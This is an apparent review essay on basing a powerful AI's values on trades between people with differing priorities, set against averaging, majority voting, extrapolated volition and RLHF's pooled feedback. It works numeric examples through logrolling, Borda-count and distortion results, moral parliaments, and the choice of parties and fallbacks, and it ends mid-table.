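# Gains from trade across differing values as a basis for aligning powerful AI

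## Trading across values, compared with averaging and extrapolating them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Part of this is value specification, which means deciding which aims and limits a system should act on and putting them in a form it can follow. For a powerful system, this is hard even before any engineering begins, because the people who will live with the system disagree about what it should do, and many of their disagreements are moral.

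Two well-known ways of handling disagreement about values are averaging people's preferences and extrapolating them, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Negotiators use another method, in which each side concedes on points it cares little about in return for what it cares about most. This is possible because people who disagree seldom care equally about every point. The parts of this method come from labour relations, economics and moral philosophy, but no one has yet used it from start to finish to set the values of a leading AI model. The trade is between people or value systems, and the AI carries out the result. Offering an AI with its own goals something in return for cooperating with humans is a different proposal.

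### A dispute over three issues

Suppose that two groups, A and B, have to agree on the values of one AI system. They want opposite settlements on three issues: how strongly the system should protect animals, what it should do to preserve heritage, and how much it should leave to local communities. Each group is a party to the agreement, though a party could also be a single person or a whole value system. Each party spreads 100 points over the three issues. The points measure utility, a score for how much an outcome matters to a party, and their spread shows intensity, how much the party cares about one issue relative to the others. If the parties settle an issue part of the way, the points count in proportion. Suppose A puts 70 points on animals and B puts 20. If the system goes 40 percent of A's way on that issue, A gets 28 points and B gets 12.

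| Issue | A's points | B's points | Meeting halfway (A / B) | Trading (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal protection | 70 | 20 | 35 / 10 | 70 / 0 |
| Heritage | 10 | 30 | 5 / 15 | 0 / 30 |
| Local autonomy | 20 | 50 | 10 / 25 | 0 / 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 / 50 | 70 / 80 |

Both groups can do better than meeting halfway on every issue, which looks fair and gives each 50 points. Meeting halfway leaves A with half of heritage and half of local autonomy, which matter little to it, and leaves B with half of animal protection, a half worth only 10 points to B. If B trades its half of animal protection for A's halves of the other two issues, A gains 35 points and loses 15, B gains 40 and loses 10, and they end at 70 and 80. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling, which means conceding on an issue one cares little about in return for a concession on one that matters more.

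The move from 50 and 50 to 70 and 80 is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The agreement is efficient because no further Pareto improvement is possible. If A also took a fifth of local autonomy, A would rise to 74 but B would fall to 70.

Now let B have A's weights, 70, 10 and 20, while still wanting the opposite on every issue. Giving A animal protection and B the rest yields 70 and 30, and B would rather meet halfway. No other package helps. Write *x* for the share of an issue that goes A's way, and *a* and *b* for the points that A and B put on it. A's score is the sum of *ax* over the three issues, B's is the sum of *b*(1 − *x*), and together they come to

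100 + Σ (*a* − *b*)*x*.

When *a* equals *b* on every issue, the sum on the right is zero and the total stays at 100 whatever the parties agree to. With the original weights, the best total is 150. The extra 50 points are the difference between A's weight of 70 and B's weight of 20 on animal protection. Strictly, the ratio of *a* to *b* has to vary across issues for both parties to gain from trade. It is 3.5 for animal protection, 0.4 for local autonomy and about 0.33 for heritage, so A should press its claim on animal protection first and give way on heritage first.

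With identical weights, A and B can only engage in distributive bargaining, which divides a fixed amount. Different weights also allow integrative bargaining, which increases the total benefit. Real negotiations usually mix the two, and *Negotiation Analysis* (Sebenius, 1992) describes a tension between cooperative moves that create value and competitive moves that claim it. A and B create value when they put together the package worth 70 and 80, and they try to claim it when they argue over that fifth of local autonomy. Theorists have devised formal rules, called bargaining solutions, for choosing one of the many efficient agreements.

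What a party will accept depends on its fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement (bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point). If A and B would otherwise toss a coin for the right to settle all three issues, each can expect 50 points, so a deal that gives A 70 and B 80 is better for both. If A would win that contest four times out of five, its fallback is 80 and it will turn down 70. They can still make a deal in which A gets animal protection and three fifths of local autonomy. That gives A 82 and B 50, against the 80 and 20 they could expect from the contest. But A gets a better agreement than before because it is stronger outside the negotiation.

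### Three things that averaging can mean

"Averaging" can refer to procedures that treat A and B very differently. One is the halfway settlement, which averages positions by placing the system midway between the two groups' demands on each issue. It makes no use of the weights, and it leaves both groups worse off than they need to be.

Another method is to count votes. If A has 51 members out of 100 and everyone votes on each issue in turn, A wins all three and the score is 100 to 0, even though B cares more about two of them, because every vote counts the same however much the voter cares. If two of A's members switched to B, the score would be 0 to 100. Legislators have long got around this problem by logrolling, which means trading votes across issues that would otherwise be decided separately. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes the familiar case of an independent senator who holds the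 balance of power and supports several government bills in exchange for the one policy that matters most to the senator.

The third procedure adds utilities over the whole bundle and chooses the package with the highest total, which in the example is the one worth 70 and 80. Trade leads to the same package, and adding utilities is just as sensitive to how strongly each party cares. Trade therefore doesn't beat averaging in general, and the case for preferring it to this kind of averaging has to rest on other grounds.

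Trading differs from adding up utilities partly because it requires consent. Suppose A instead gives animal protection 40 points and the other two issues 30 each, while B gives them 30, 35 and 35. The highest total, 110, comes from giving A animal protection and B the other two issues. Maximizing total utility favors this split, even though A gets only 40 points, ten fewer than by meeting halfway, and B gets 70. But if meeting halfway is the fallback, A can refuse, so B has to offer more. If B offers half of heritage, A gets 55 and B gets 52.5. The total drops to 107.5, but both get more than the 50 points they would each get by meeting halfway.

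Adding A's points to B's makes sense only if a point means the same thing to both. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no test can compare the size of one person's satisfaction with another's. *A Labor Theory of Negotiation* (Cohen, 2020) describes how economists who took that view gave up on measuring a common good and asked only whether individuals judged themselves better off. Giving every party 100 points makes their total stakes equal by convention, which does not answer Robbins. If someone decided that B's concerns were four times as weighty and multiplied B's original scores by four, B would have 80 points on animal protection against A's 70, and giving B everything would produce the highest total.

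A bargain is less exposed to this problem. To know that 70 and 80 improves on 50 and 50, we need only each party's own comparison of the two outcomes. Multiplying all of B's scores by four changes neither comparison, nor does it change the order of the ratios. Ord likewise notes that the analysis in *Moral Trade*, which uses diagrams that plot each option by its worth to each party, doesn't require a meaningful zero point or scale.

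Trading across values reduces the need for comparisons between parties but does not remove it. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, whose 1965 study of labour negotiations gave integrative bargaining its modern form, held that such comparisons were "difficult but essential" when one side must make a sacrifice so that the other can gain. Comparisons may also be needed when the parties choose among several efficient agreements.

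Relying on consent also has a drawback. A bargain favours whoever could do well without it, as it favoured A, who had better odds in the contest, whereas a sum can count everyone equally. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, accepts that compromises reflect power, whatever people's intuitions about fairness and democracy, and that a party with better prospects in a fight will get more of what it wants. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to justify an AI's values to the people who live under them, and it makes the choice of fallback a moral question as well as a technical one.

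### Extrapolating what people would want

The best-known proposal for extrapolation is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but does not help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the choice Fred would make if he knew where the diamond was.

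A person's volition also reflects what they would prefer after thinking longer or more cleverly, and the kind of person they wish to be. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives Steve's cruelty as the reason, but his real motive is a hatred that he believes could never justify killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Because people develop in one another's company, the extrapolation also has to cover how they would have grown together, rather than what each would conclude alone. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is the part on which the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should begin by working out this volition and acting on it, and that the result could then replace the procedure itself with something people would like better.

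Yudkowsky also takes strength of preference into account, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing a particular outcome would take less agreement than steering towards one. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open, and if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should stop guessing and call a programmer or shut down safely.

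Extrapolation and trade differ in how they handle a disagreement that persists. In the case of animal protection, a system using extrapolation would consider whether A and B would still be opposed if both knew everything about what animals experience. If they would not, the dispute rested on a mistake, and a bargain would have compensated one side for tolerating the other's error. If they would, the system has no shared wish to act on for that issue, and a strong preference on one side mainly blocks the other. Trade can still go on, because it doesn't require A and B to agree about animals, only to differ in how much they care about animals compared with heritage and autonomy. How often reflection would make values converge is a separate and disputed question.

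Trade also requires much less information than extrapolation. A's and B's present weights are enough to find the package worth 70 and 80. To extrapolate, an AI would need a detailed model of each person's mind and a defensible account of what counts as thinking better, a task Yudkowsky considered hopeless for ordinary programming. The two methods can be combined, since extrapolation addresses which preferences should count and trade addresses what to do when those preferences conflict. The parties would then bargain using the weights they would have after reflection.

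Yudkowsky raised an objection to compromise that any trading scheme has to answer. A few days after drafting rules for balancing wishes against each other, he began to doubt whether they should be built into the starting point. He accepted a world that required compromise in writing rules, but not in writing the rules for changing rules, because people who must compromise on how to end compromise will rarely end it. This objection has force against a bargain among today's parties that no one can reopen, but less against an agreement that includes terms for its own revision.

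### From labour disputes to moral trade

The word "integrative" goes back to Mary Parker Follett, an American reformer who wrote about democracy and industrial conflict in the 1910s and 1920s. Follett disliked bargaining between organised labour and capital as a permanent arrangement, because it settled wages by relative power and left each side's aims unchanged. Cohen argues that later scholars misread her alternative. Follett used "integration" to mean that the values of workers and managers who shared control of an enterprise would change as they worked together. That is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of people growing up together than to a swap of concessions.

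Walton and McKersie introduced the swap. In their model, the parties arrive with their preferences already formed and look for an arrangement that leaves both better off than the status quo. They separated "issues", where the total value is fixed, from "problems", where it depends on the solution. In one of their techniques, utility matching, each side puts forward the item that it values most and the other side values least. A's claim on animal protection is such an item. B has none, because it cares most about local autonomy, but A would give up less by conceding on heritage. Cohen points out that they were writing at the height of American union membership, and that their theory relied on the idea of two sides with comparable bargaining power. Later versions dropped that assumption and took as given whatever the parties brought to the negotiation.

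In *Howard Raiffa*, Keeney (2022) credits the decision theorist with turning the study of negotiation into a discipline, negotiation analysis, with a 1982 book. Keeney thinks most knowledge of negotiation before then was "basically art and folklore". In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, a set of additions to a later book, Raiffa states the principle relevant here, that "differences beget joint gains". He was writing about parties who share financial risks and differ in how likely they think an outcome is, how much risk they will bear and how they value money over time.

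David Lax and James Sebenius had by then drawn up a fuller list of differences in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), covering relative valuation, forecasts, attitudes to risk and time, and capabilities. They also replaced "integrative bargaining" with "creating value", which Sebenius thought would mean more to a broad audience. In a later piece on designing deals, Lax and Sebenius illustrate a difference in priorities with the talks between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai. The two countries' positions on where to draw the border were incompatible, but Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty. The negotiators first had to see that these were separate issues. A demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag then gave each country most of what it wanted.

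Most of this work dealt with wages, prices and territory. Tomasik's essay applied the reasoning to whole systems of value, and to AI. In its example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on the future. The ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while the welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most habitats. If each side has an even chance, and scores 100 for winning and 0 for losing, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on, and to preserve some of every species. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might find this about 60 percent as good as total victory, in which case each side would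 get 60 for certain.

The gain depends on which animals are lost. If the ecologists valued every animal equally, losing 60 percent of them would leave 40 points, and the total would be back at 100. Tomasik made up the figures, so they aren't evidence about real ecologists, but the example has the same structure as the one with A and B, with kinds of animals in place of issues. Some agents would also rather gamble than accept a guaranteed share. If an agent values a share in proportion to its square, an even chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

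Ord brought the idea into moral philosophy and named it moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. His main example involves two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because meat production causes suffering. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries, and he does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and either can end the arrangement at any time. Paul likes many vegetarian dishes, so the change is easy for him, and the trade sends several hundred dollars a year to a cause he thinks is important. Victoria would not have given that much just to help the poor, but by getting Paul to stop eating meat she roughly doubles the good she does for animals.

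Victoria and Paul do not strictly oppose each other, since Paul is indifferent to animals. Ord adds a harder case. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the gifts would cancel out, both can do better by sending the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. People with directly opposed views on one issue can trade if something else matters to both of them. Ord points out that this fits ordinary economic theory, because economists already count moral preferences among the preferences that people trade on. However, there are almost no markets or institutions for such trades.

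The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc later extended the analysis in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, which imagines a vegetarian who is indifferent about software and a campaigner for open-source software who is nearly indifferent about food. Each adopts the other's rule for a year. The more intensely people care about one issue to the exclusion of others, the more room they have for such trades, and Pelc likens the mechanism to issue linkage in bargaining theory. In two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans, large majorities were open to moral trades over party politics, and smaller majorities to trades over reproductive rights. Pelc also sees political polarisation as a limit on moral trade. As people's views on religion, culture and morals line up with their party, it gets harder to find an issue that one side cares about and the other does not mind conceding.

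## What training on pooled feedback does with strength of preference

Developers already have to decide what an AI model should do when people disagree, so a method based on trade has to improve on what they do now. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers normally pool this feedback, meaning they merge everyone's judgments into one training signal regardless of who gave them. The pooled signal contains a good deal of information about which answers people prefer but much less about how strongly they prefer them, which A and B need to know to trade.

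### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. Developers first show people a prompt with two possible answers and ask which answer is better. They then use the choices to fit a reward model, a function *r* that gives every answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring answer *y* to answer *z* depends only on the gap between the scores:

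P(*y* preferred to *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The formula suits annotators who share one standard and sometimes make mistakes in applying it, but annotators may also disagree because their values differ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in their June 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that fitting a single score then settles the disagreement by an unstated rule. Replacing annotators with a written list of principles moves the problem to the drafting of the list, where someone still has to combine people's views.

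Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the leading laboratories still depend on pooled comparisons. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that aligning language models typically relies on human preference feedback, more often comparisons than numerical ratings. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments simplify the data further by keeping only the majority label when annotators disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but describes some of this work as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". Because these surveys rest on published papers, they are good evidence that pooling remains the standard method in the literature, but weaker evidence about how much of a current model's behaviour comes from it.

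### The fitted score is a Borda count

The second step implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues show that if developers had unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the fitted reward would rank the answers in order of their Borda scores.

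The proof is short. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that minimize a loss, and at the minimum the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's score is zero. Writing out that condition for an answer *y* gives

Borda(*y*) = average over alternatives *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The left side is how often people chose *y*, and the right side is how often they would choose it according to the fitted scores. Because σ is increasing and every answer is compared with the same alternatives, the right side is larger for one answer than for another exactly when its reward is higher. The identity predates computers, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Real reward models match it only roughly, because they score far more answers than their training data contains. Theorists have constructed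 cases in which a restricted reward model ranks one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

A Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable, and critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. Suppose there are five answers to a prompt and everyone ranks the same one second. That answer beats three of its four rivals in every ranking, so it scores 0.75. Another answer is ranked first by 60 percent of people and last by the other 40 percent, so it scores 0.6. The first answer wins, although a majority prefers the other. If the 60 percent came to care ten times as much about their favourite, they would still make the same choices and its score would still be 0.6.

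Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 50. Users then gain 9.2 points on average from a mention, but mentioning the grant wins only a fifth of the comparisons. The paper also warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so there is some case for a rule that gives less weight to strength of preference.

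A Borda count preserves some information about strength of preference if people compare whole packages. If each of the three issues in the dispute between A and B goes entirely to one side, there are eight possible packages. A ranks the traded package above four of the other seven, and B ranks it above six. If the groups are the same size, the traded package wins 10 of its 14 comparisons, more than any other, so a Borda count would choose it. But pooling misses the trade when people judge one issue at a time. For example, two answers to a question about farming may differ on animal protection but hardly at all on heritage. Someone's choice between them shows which side they are on, but not what they would give up to win.

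### A random labeller for every query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) studies what happens when a model faces a long series of such choices. It assumes that utility is linear. Each option has a list of features, each person *n* has a list of weights θₙ, and the option's utility to that person is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. A query is a choice between two options whose features differ by α. The product α·θₙ is what the person gains if the first option wins rather than the second. Its sign shows which option the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly.

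The AI model has weights θ of its own and picks the first option with probability σ(α·θ). The paper sums up its behaviour in an impact vector:

ψ(θ) = average over queries of α(σ(α·θ) − ½).

This vector gives the amount of each feature that the model delivers, compared with tossing a coin on every query. A person's welfare is θₙ·ψ. The achievable impacts form a convex solid with flat faces, and maximizing total welfare means finding the point in that solid farthest along a fixed direction.

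The dispute between A and B fits this model with one feature per issue. If we count A's side as positive, A's weights are (70, 10, 20) and B's are (−20, −30, −50). Tossing a coin on every query gives each group 50 points in expectation, the same as meeting halfway. The two sets of weights add up to (50, −20, −30), so total welfare is highest under the trade, where A gets its way on the first issue and B on the other two.

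Suppose a model meets the same mix of queries in use as in training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each person's expected welfare is then the same under RLHF on pooled feedback as under a much cruder procedure, which answers each query by picking one of its labellers at random and doing what that labeller chose. This follows from a condition like the one behind the Borda result. Training settles where the model's choice frequencies match the labellers' after each query is weighted by its features, and the impact vector depends only on these weighted frequencies.

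If A and B supply equally many labellers, each query concerns one issue, and everyone votes for their own side, then each issue goes A's way half the time. Both groups can therefore expect only 50 points, the same as from coin tosses. The trade could have gained A another 20 points and B another 30, but no one proposed it.

People choose less consistently when they care less, so their pooled choices slightly reflect strength of preference. Suppose someone with all 100 points at stake would choose the wrong option 1 percent of the time, and that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the error rate for smaller stakes. A's members back animal protection 96 percent of the time, while B's members oppose it only 71 percent of the time. The trained model sides with A on animals in 62 percent of cases and with B on the other two issues in about 60 percent. A expects 56 points and B expects 55, still far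 short of 70 and 80. Labellers also gain by overstating how much they care, and procedures that prevent this do so by ignoring strength of preference.

The random-labeller result assumes that the model gives each answer as often as it learned to. Developers can also push a model harder towards high-scoring answers, and Halpern and colleagues note that a small gap in reward can then shift a large share of its answers. With 51 labellers from A and 49 from B, the random labeller gives A 51 percent of each issue. A model that always gives the higher-scoring answer would give A all three issues, as would a majority vote on each issue.

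### The worst case and four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a random dictatorship, which draws one person by fixed odds and applies that person's ideal model, can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the achievable total welfare, depending on people's preferences. Pooled RLHF approaches this rule if labellers always choose the option they prefer and each contributes the same share of the labels on every query.

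The danger arises when a few people care intensely about something that nearly everyone else weakly opposes. Suppose one person in a hundred has 1,000 points at stake on an issue, and the other 99 have one point each on the opposite side. Siding with the one person yields about 450 points more than tossing a coin would on average. The random labeller sides with the majority 99 times in 100 and on average yields about 440 points less than a coin. These totals rely on comparing strength of preference between people, which Robbins rejected.

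The proof uses a subtler case. When everyone's interests are added up, the opposed ones cancel out and leave a slight benefit that everyone shares. But each person's ideal model is devoted almost entirely to advancing their own side of the conflict, so the shared benefit is lost. Ord's two donors on opposite sides of the gun debate resolve a similar situation by trading.

Real preferences may be less hostile. The researchers fitted weights to people's choices in four domains and calculated how far total welfare would fall below its maximum under a random dictatorship with equal odds for everyone. In the kidney data, people made about 400 choices each about which of two patients should receive a transplant. The food data come from 19 people with a stake in a charity that passes on surplus food. Moral Machine is a large online experiment with trolley problems, in which people choose which of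 two groups of characters to save. Community Alignment contains judgments of language models' answers, and the researchers used 2,387 of its annotators. The majority margin in the table is the gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a query, averaged over queries. It is 1 when everyone agrees on every query and 0 when every query splits people evenly.

| Choices about | People differ mostly in | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
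|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Magnitude | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | Direction | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | Magnitude | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Direction | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are limited, which is evidence that the worst case is not typical. These data did not generally show an intense minority opposed to a lukewarm majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues connect the limited losses to the kind of disagreement they found. In the kidney and food data, people largely agreed on which features were good but differed over how much each should count. In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data, many features had large numbers of people both for and against them.

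But that distinction does not explain the order of the losses, since the food data lost more than the language-model data. The majority margin explains it better. People who all want food to go to poorer and nearer recipients can still split over whether to choose the poorer or the nearer one, and each such split makes the random dictatorship perform worse. A and B split evenly on every query, so their margin is zero and the system loses everything it could have gained over tossing a coin. That loss is much larger than in any of the four datasets. Even so, if the loss were two fifths, a better method could recover a lot.

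These percentages are tentative. The fitted weights for how much people care are based on how consistently they choose, so someone who answers carelessly looks indifferent. On held-out choices, the weights predicted 88 percent of choices about kidneys but only 60 percent in Moral Machine, where guessing would get 50. The food data cover very few people. The results do not seem to depend on the linear model, though. When the researchers allowed utility to curve, decisions based on the simpler model lost at most 4 percent of welfare. The dangerous pattern could still occur in other disputes. A small religious community that depends on ritual slaughter, facing a majority with a mild preference for banning it, would come close.

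Total welfare can also be high while some individuals lose. Some of the Community Alignment annotators did worse under the model that maximized total welfare than they would have from coin tosses, as some did under pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship. Those who lost under the total-maximizing model would have had reason to refuse it if coin tosses had been the fallback. Setting a minimum for each person prevents such losses but lowers the average somewhat.

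### What a better method could recover from the same comparisons

RLHF is only one way of using comparisons, and a fair test of trade would set it against the best alternative. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average utility a model could have achieved and the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of what was possible. Utilities in their analysis run from 0 to 1, and each person follows a private Bradley–Terry model in which β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

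D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ).

This proof also relies on an intense minority. A few people get utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and a tiny amount from each of the rest. The groups are sized so that every comparison splits 50 to 50. The special answer's average utility is D(β) times that of any other, but the data would look the same whichever answer was special, so no method can do better than guessing. If a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1 percent of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and D(β) is 2.34. As choices become more reliable, β and the bound both rise, because perfectly reliable choices carry no information about strength of preference.

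The bound applies to any procedure that starts from one comparison per person, so it would also apply to a bargaining scheme that started there. Finding the trade between A and B requires more information from each person than a single comparison.

Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, does as well as the bound allows. It uses no reward scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in the pooled comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D(β), however close the model has to stay to its starting point, and they consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without the penalty for drifting, its distortion is at most the square of D(β), about 5.5 in the same example, and for large β it can be about twice that of Nash learning. When the model has to stay close to its starting point, RLHF's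 distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the pairs that people compare are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

In the exponential case, RLHF favours the intense minority. Nearly all the comparisons pit one of two less popular answers against a third, popular one. A tiny group loves one of the less popular answers, while the large majority mildly prefers the other. Because the tiny group chooses its answer so consistently, that answer wins slightly more often against the popular one and gets a higher reward. If the starting model almost never gives the popular answer, the choice in training is between the other two, and the result is the one that hardly anyone wants. The main problem with pooling is therefore that reward is only loosely related to what people stand to gain, more than any consistent bias against minorities.

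Developers can also avoid some conflicts by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a model that is given each user's group memberships. Given enough comparisons, the method achieves the bound D(β) for every group, even when the groups overlap, and comes close to a distortion of 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer. The paper tests the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Coffee suits this approach because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. Separate answers would not settle A and B's disagreement about how the system treats animals, because the animals' treatment is the same for both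 groups, whatever answers each sees.

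## Choosing the parties, the issues and the fallback

Before A and B can bargain, someone has to decide who counts as a party, which issues the parties will settle together and what each gets if they fail to agree. These choices can change the outcome as much as the bargaining does, and a developer could make all of them without asking anyone.

### Drawing up the list of parties

The people who write an AI system's values often have less at stake than others do. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the question of whose interests count, badly specified objectives, and poor information as separate sources of misalignment. A system could be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still serve one group at the expense of another. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that the software affects most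 are the least able to get it corrected.

In principle, every affected person could be a party, but millions of people can't negotiate with one another, so someone has to sort them into groups. The choice of groups, and how each group instructs its negotiator, can change the outcome even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose A's and B's members live in two regions, and A has 51 of every 100 people in each. If the parties are A and B, they can trade their way to scores of 70 and 80. If the parties are the regions, and each region instructs its negotiator by majority vote on each issue, both negotiators demand what A wants. A then wins every issue and B scores 0, just as in a direct majority vote. If each region instead adds up its members' points, both negotiators ask for the traded package from the start, and B scores 80 again.

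The parties' weights matter as well as their boundaries. If every party has an equal say, B can gain by splitting into two parties. Weighting each party by its share of the population removes that advantage. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses weights of this kind, raising each group's utility to the power of its size and then multiplying the results. Two identical halves of a group then count for as much as the whole, because *x*ᵃ times *x*ᵇ equals *x*ᵃ⁺ᵇ.

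### Moral theories as parties

The parties could also be moral theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion of a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates negotiate on behalf of moral theories when a decision-maker is unsure which theory is right. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be true. The delegates can trade votes across motions and propose new options before they vote. They believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so a majority has reason to make offers even to a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which spares the decision-maker from acting on an unlucky draw.

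In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of pigs and other vertebrates matters too, 10 percent that all animals count, including clams, and 20 percent that eating pork is simply forbidden. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates would rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, whereas 60 of the 100 have reason to bargain with the others to vote against the pie.

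Another advantage of the parliament is that splitting a theory into variants doesn't reduce its total share of seats. Suppose someone has 90 percent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10 percent in egoism. If they followed only the most likely theory, they would have to act as an egoist, because each utilitarian variant has only 9 percent. In the parliament, utilitarians would hold 90 percent of the seats however many variants there are.

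Some of the objections are serious. Newberry and Ord concede that real delegates would soon notice that no lottery took place. A parliament of actual groups would therefore have to run the lottery or lose the incentive to compromise. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. With three equal blocs of delegates, two thirds may prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds *y* to *z* and two thirds *z* to *x*, so the choice depends on which pair they vote on. Political theorists don't agree on the best design for a parliament, and Newberry and Ord admit that fully specifying theirs may be about as hard as working out ideal government.

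Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and treat the theories purely as bargainers. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for choosing an agreement, with credences as weights. The formula works without a common unit for measuring value across theories, but it has odd results. For a donor torn between charities for poor people and charities for animals, the formula can rate splitting the money no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a rule that averages each option's worth over the theories. By the published version of 2024, quoted in Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), they considered bargaining neither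 obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

All of this work concerns one person's uncertainty. A developer applying it to a whole population would need a credence for each theory, and a population doesn't have credences. Using the developer's own credences would put the developer back in charge. Using survey results would treat the share of people who accept a theory as the probability that it is true. For disputes between people, groups weighted by population are easier to defend.

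### Who speaks for children, future people and animals

Children, future people and animals can't tell a negotiator how they would spread 100 points. One solution is to rely on parties who care about them. Kira's parliament has no delegates for clams, but ten of its delegates represent a theory on which clams matter. But the animals' protection then depends on their supporters' bargaining strength, because compromises reflect power, as Tomasik accepts.

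The other solution is to give those who are absent their own delegate. Suppose a third delegate speaks for animals, has the same weight as A and B, and puts all 100 points on animal protection. Without an agreement, a lottery would give one of the three full control, and the animals' delegate would decide heritage and local autonomy by tossing coins. A's expected score without an agreement then rises from 50 to about 62, and B's falls to about 47. All three still prefer the traded package to the lottery, but A can now demand more. Adding the third delegate could also count the same concern twice, since A's members may have put 70 points on animal protection for the animals' sake.

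Representing future people raises a harder problem, because the parties may disagree about whether those people should exist. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people wrongs them. No delegate for future people could be neutral between these views. Children are an easier case, because guardians can speak for them now and they can judge the agreement when they grow up, which is a reason to let them reopen it then.

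### What A and B lose by settling issues one at a time

If A and B negotiate over animal protection alone, any move away from the halfway point helps one group and hurts the other. Neither has anything else to offer, so they stay there, and the same happens with heritage and local autonomy. Three separate negotiations end at 50 and 50. The table shows what the groups can reach by negotiating two or three issues together and leaving any other issue at the halfway point.

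| Issues settled together | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
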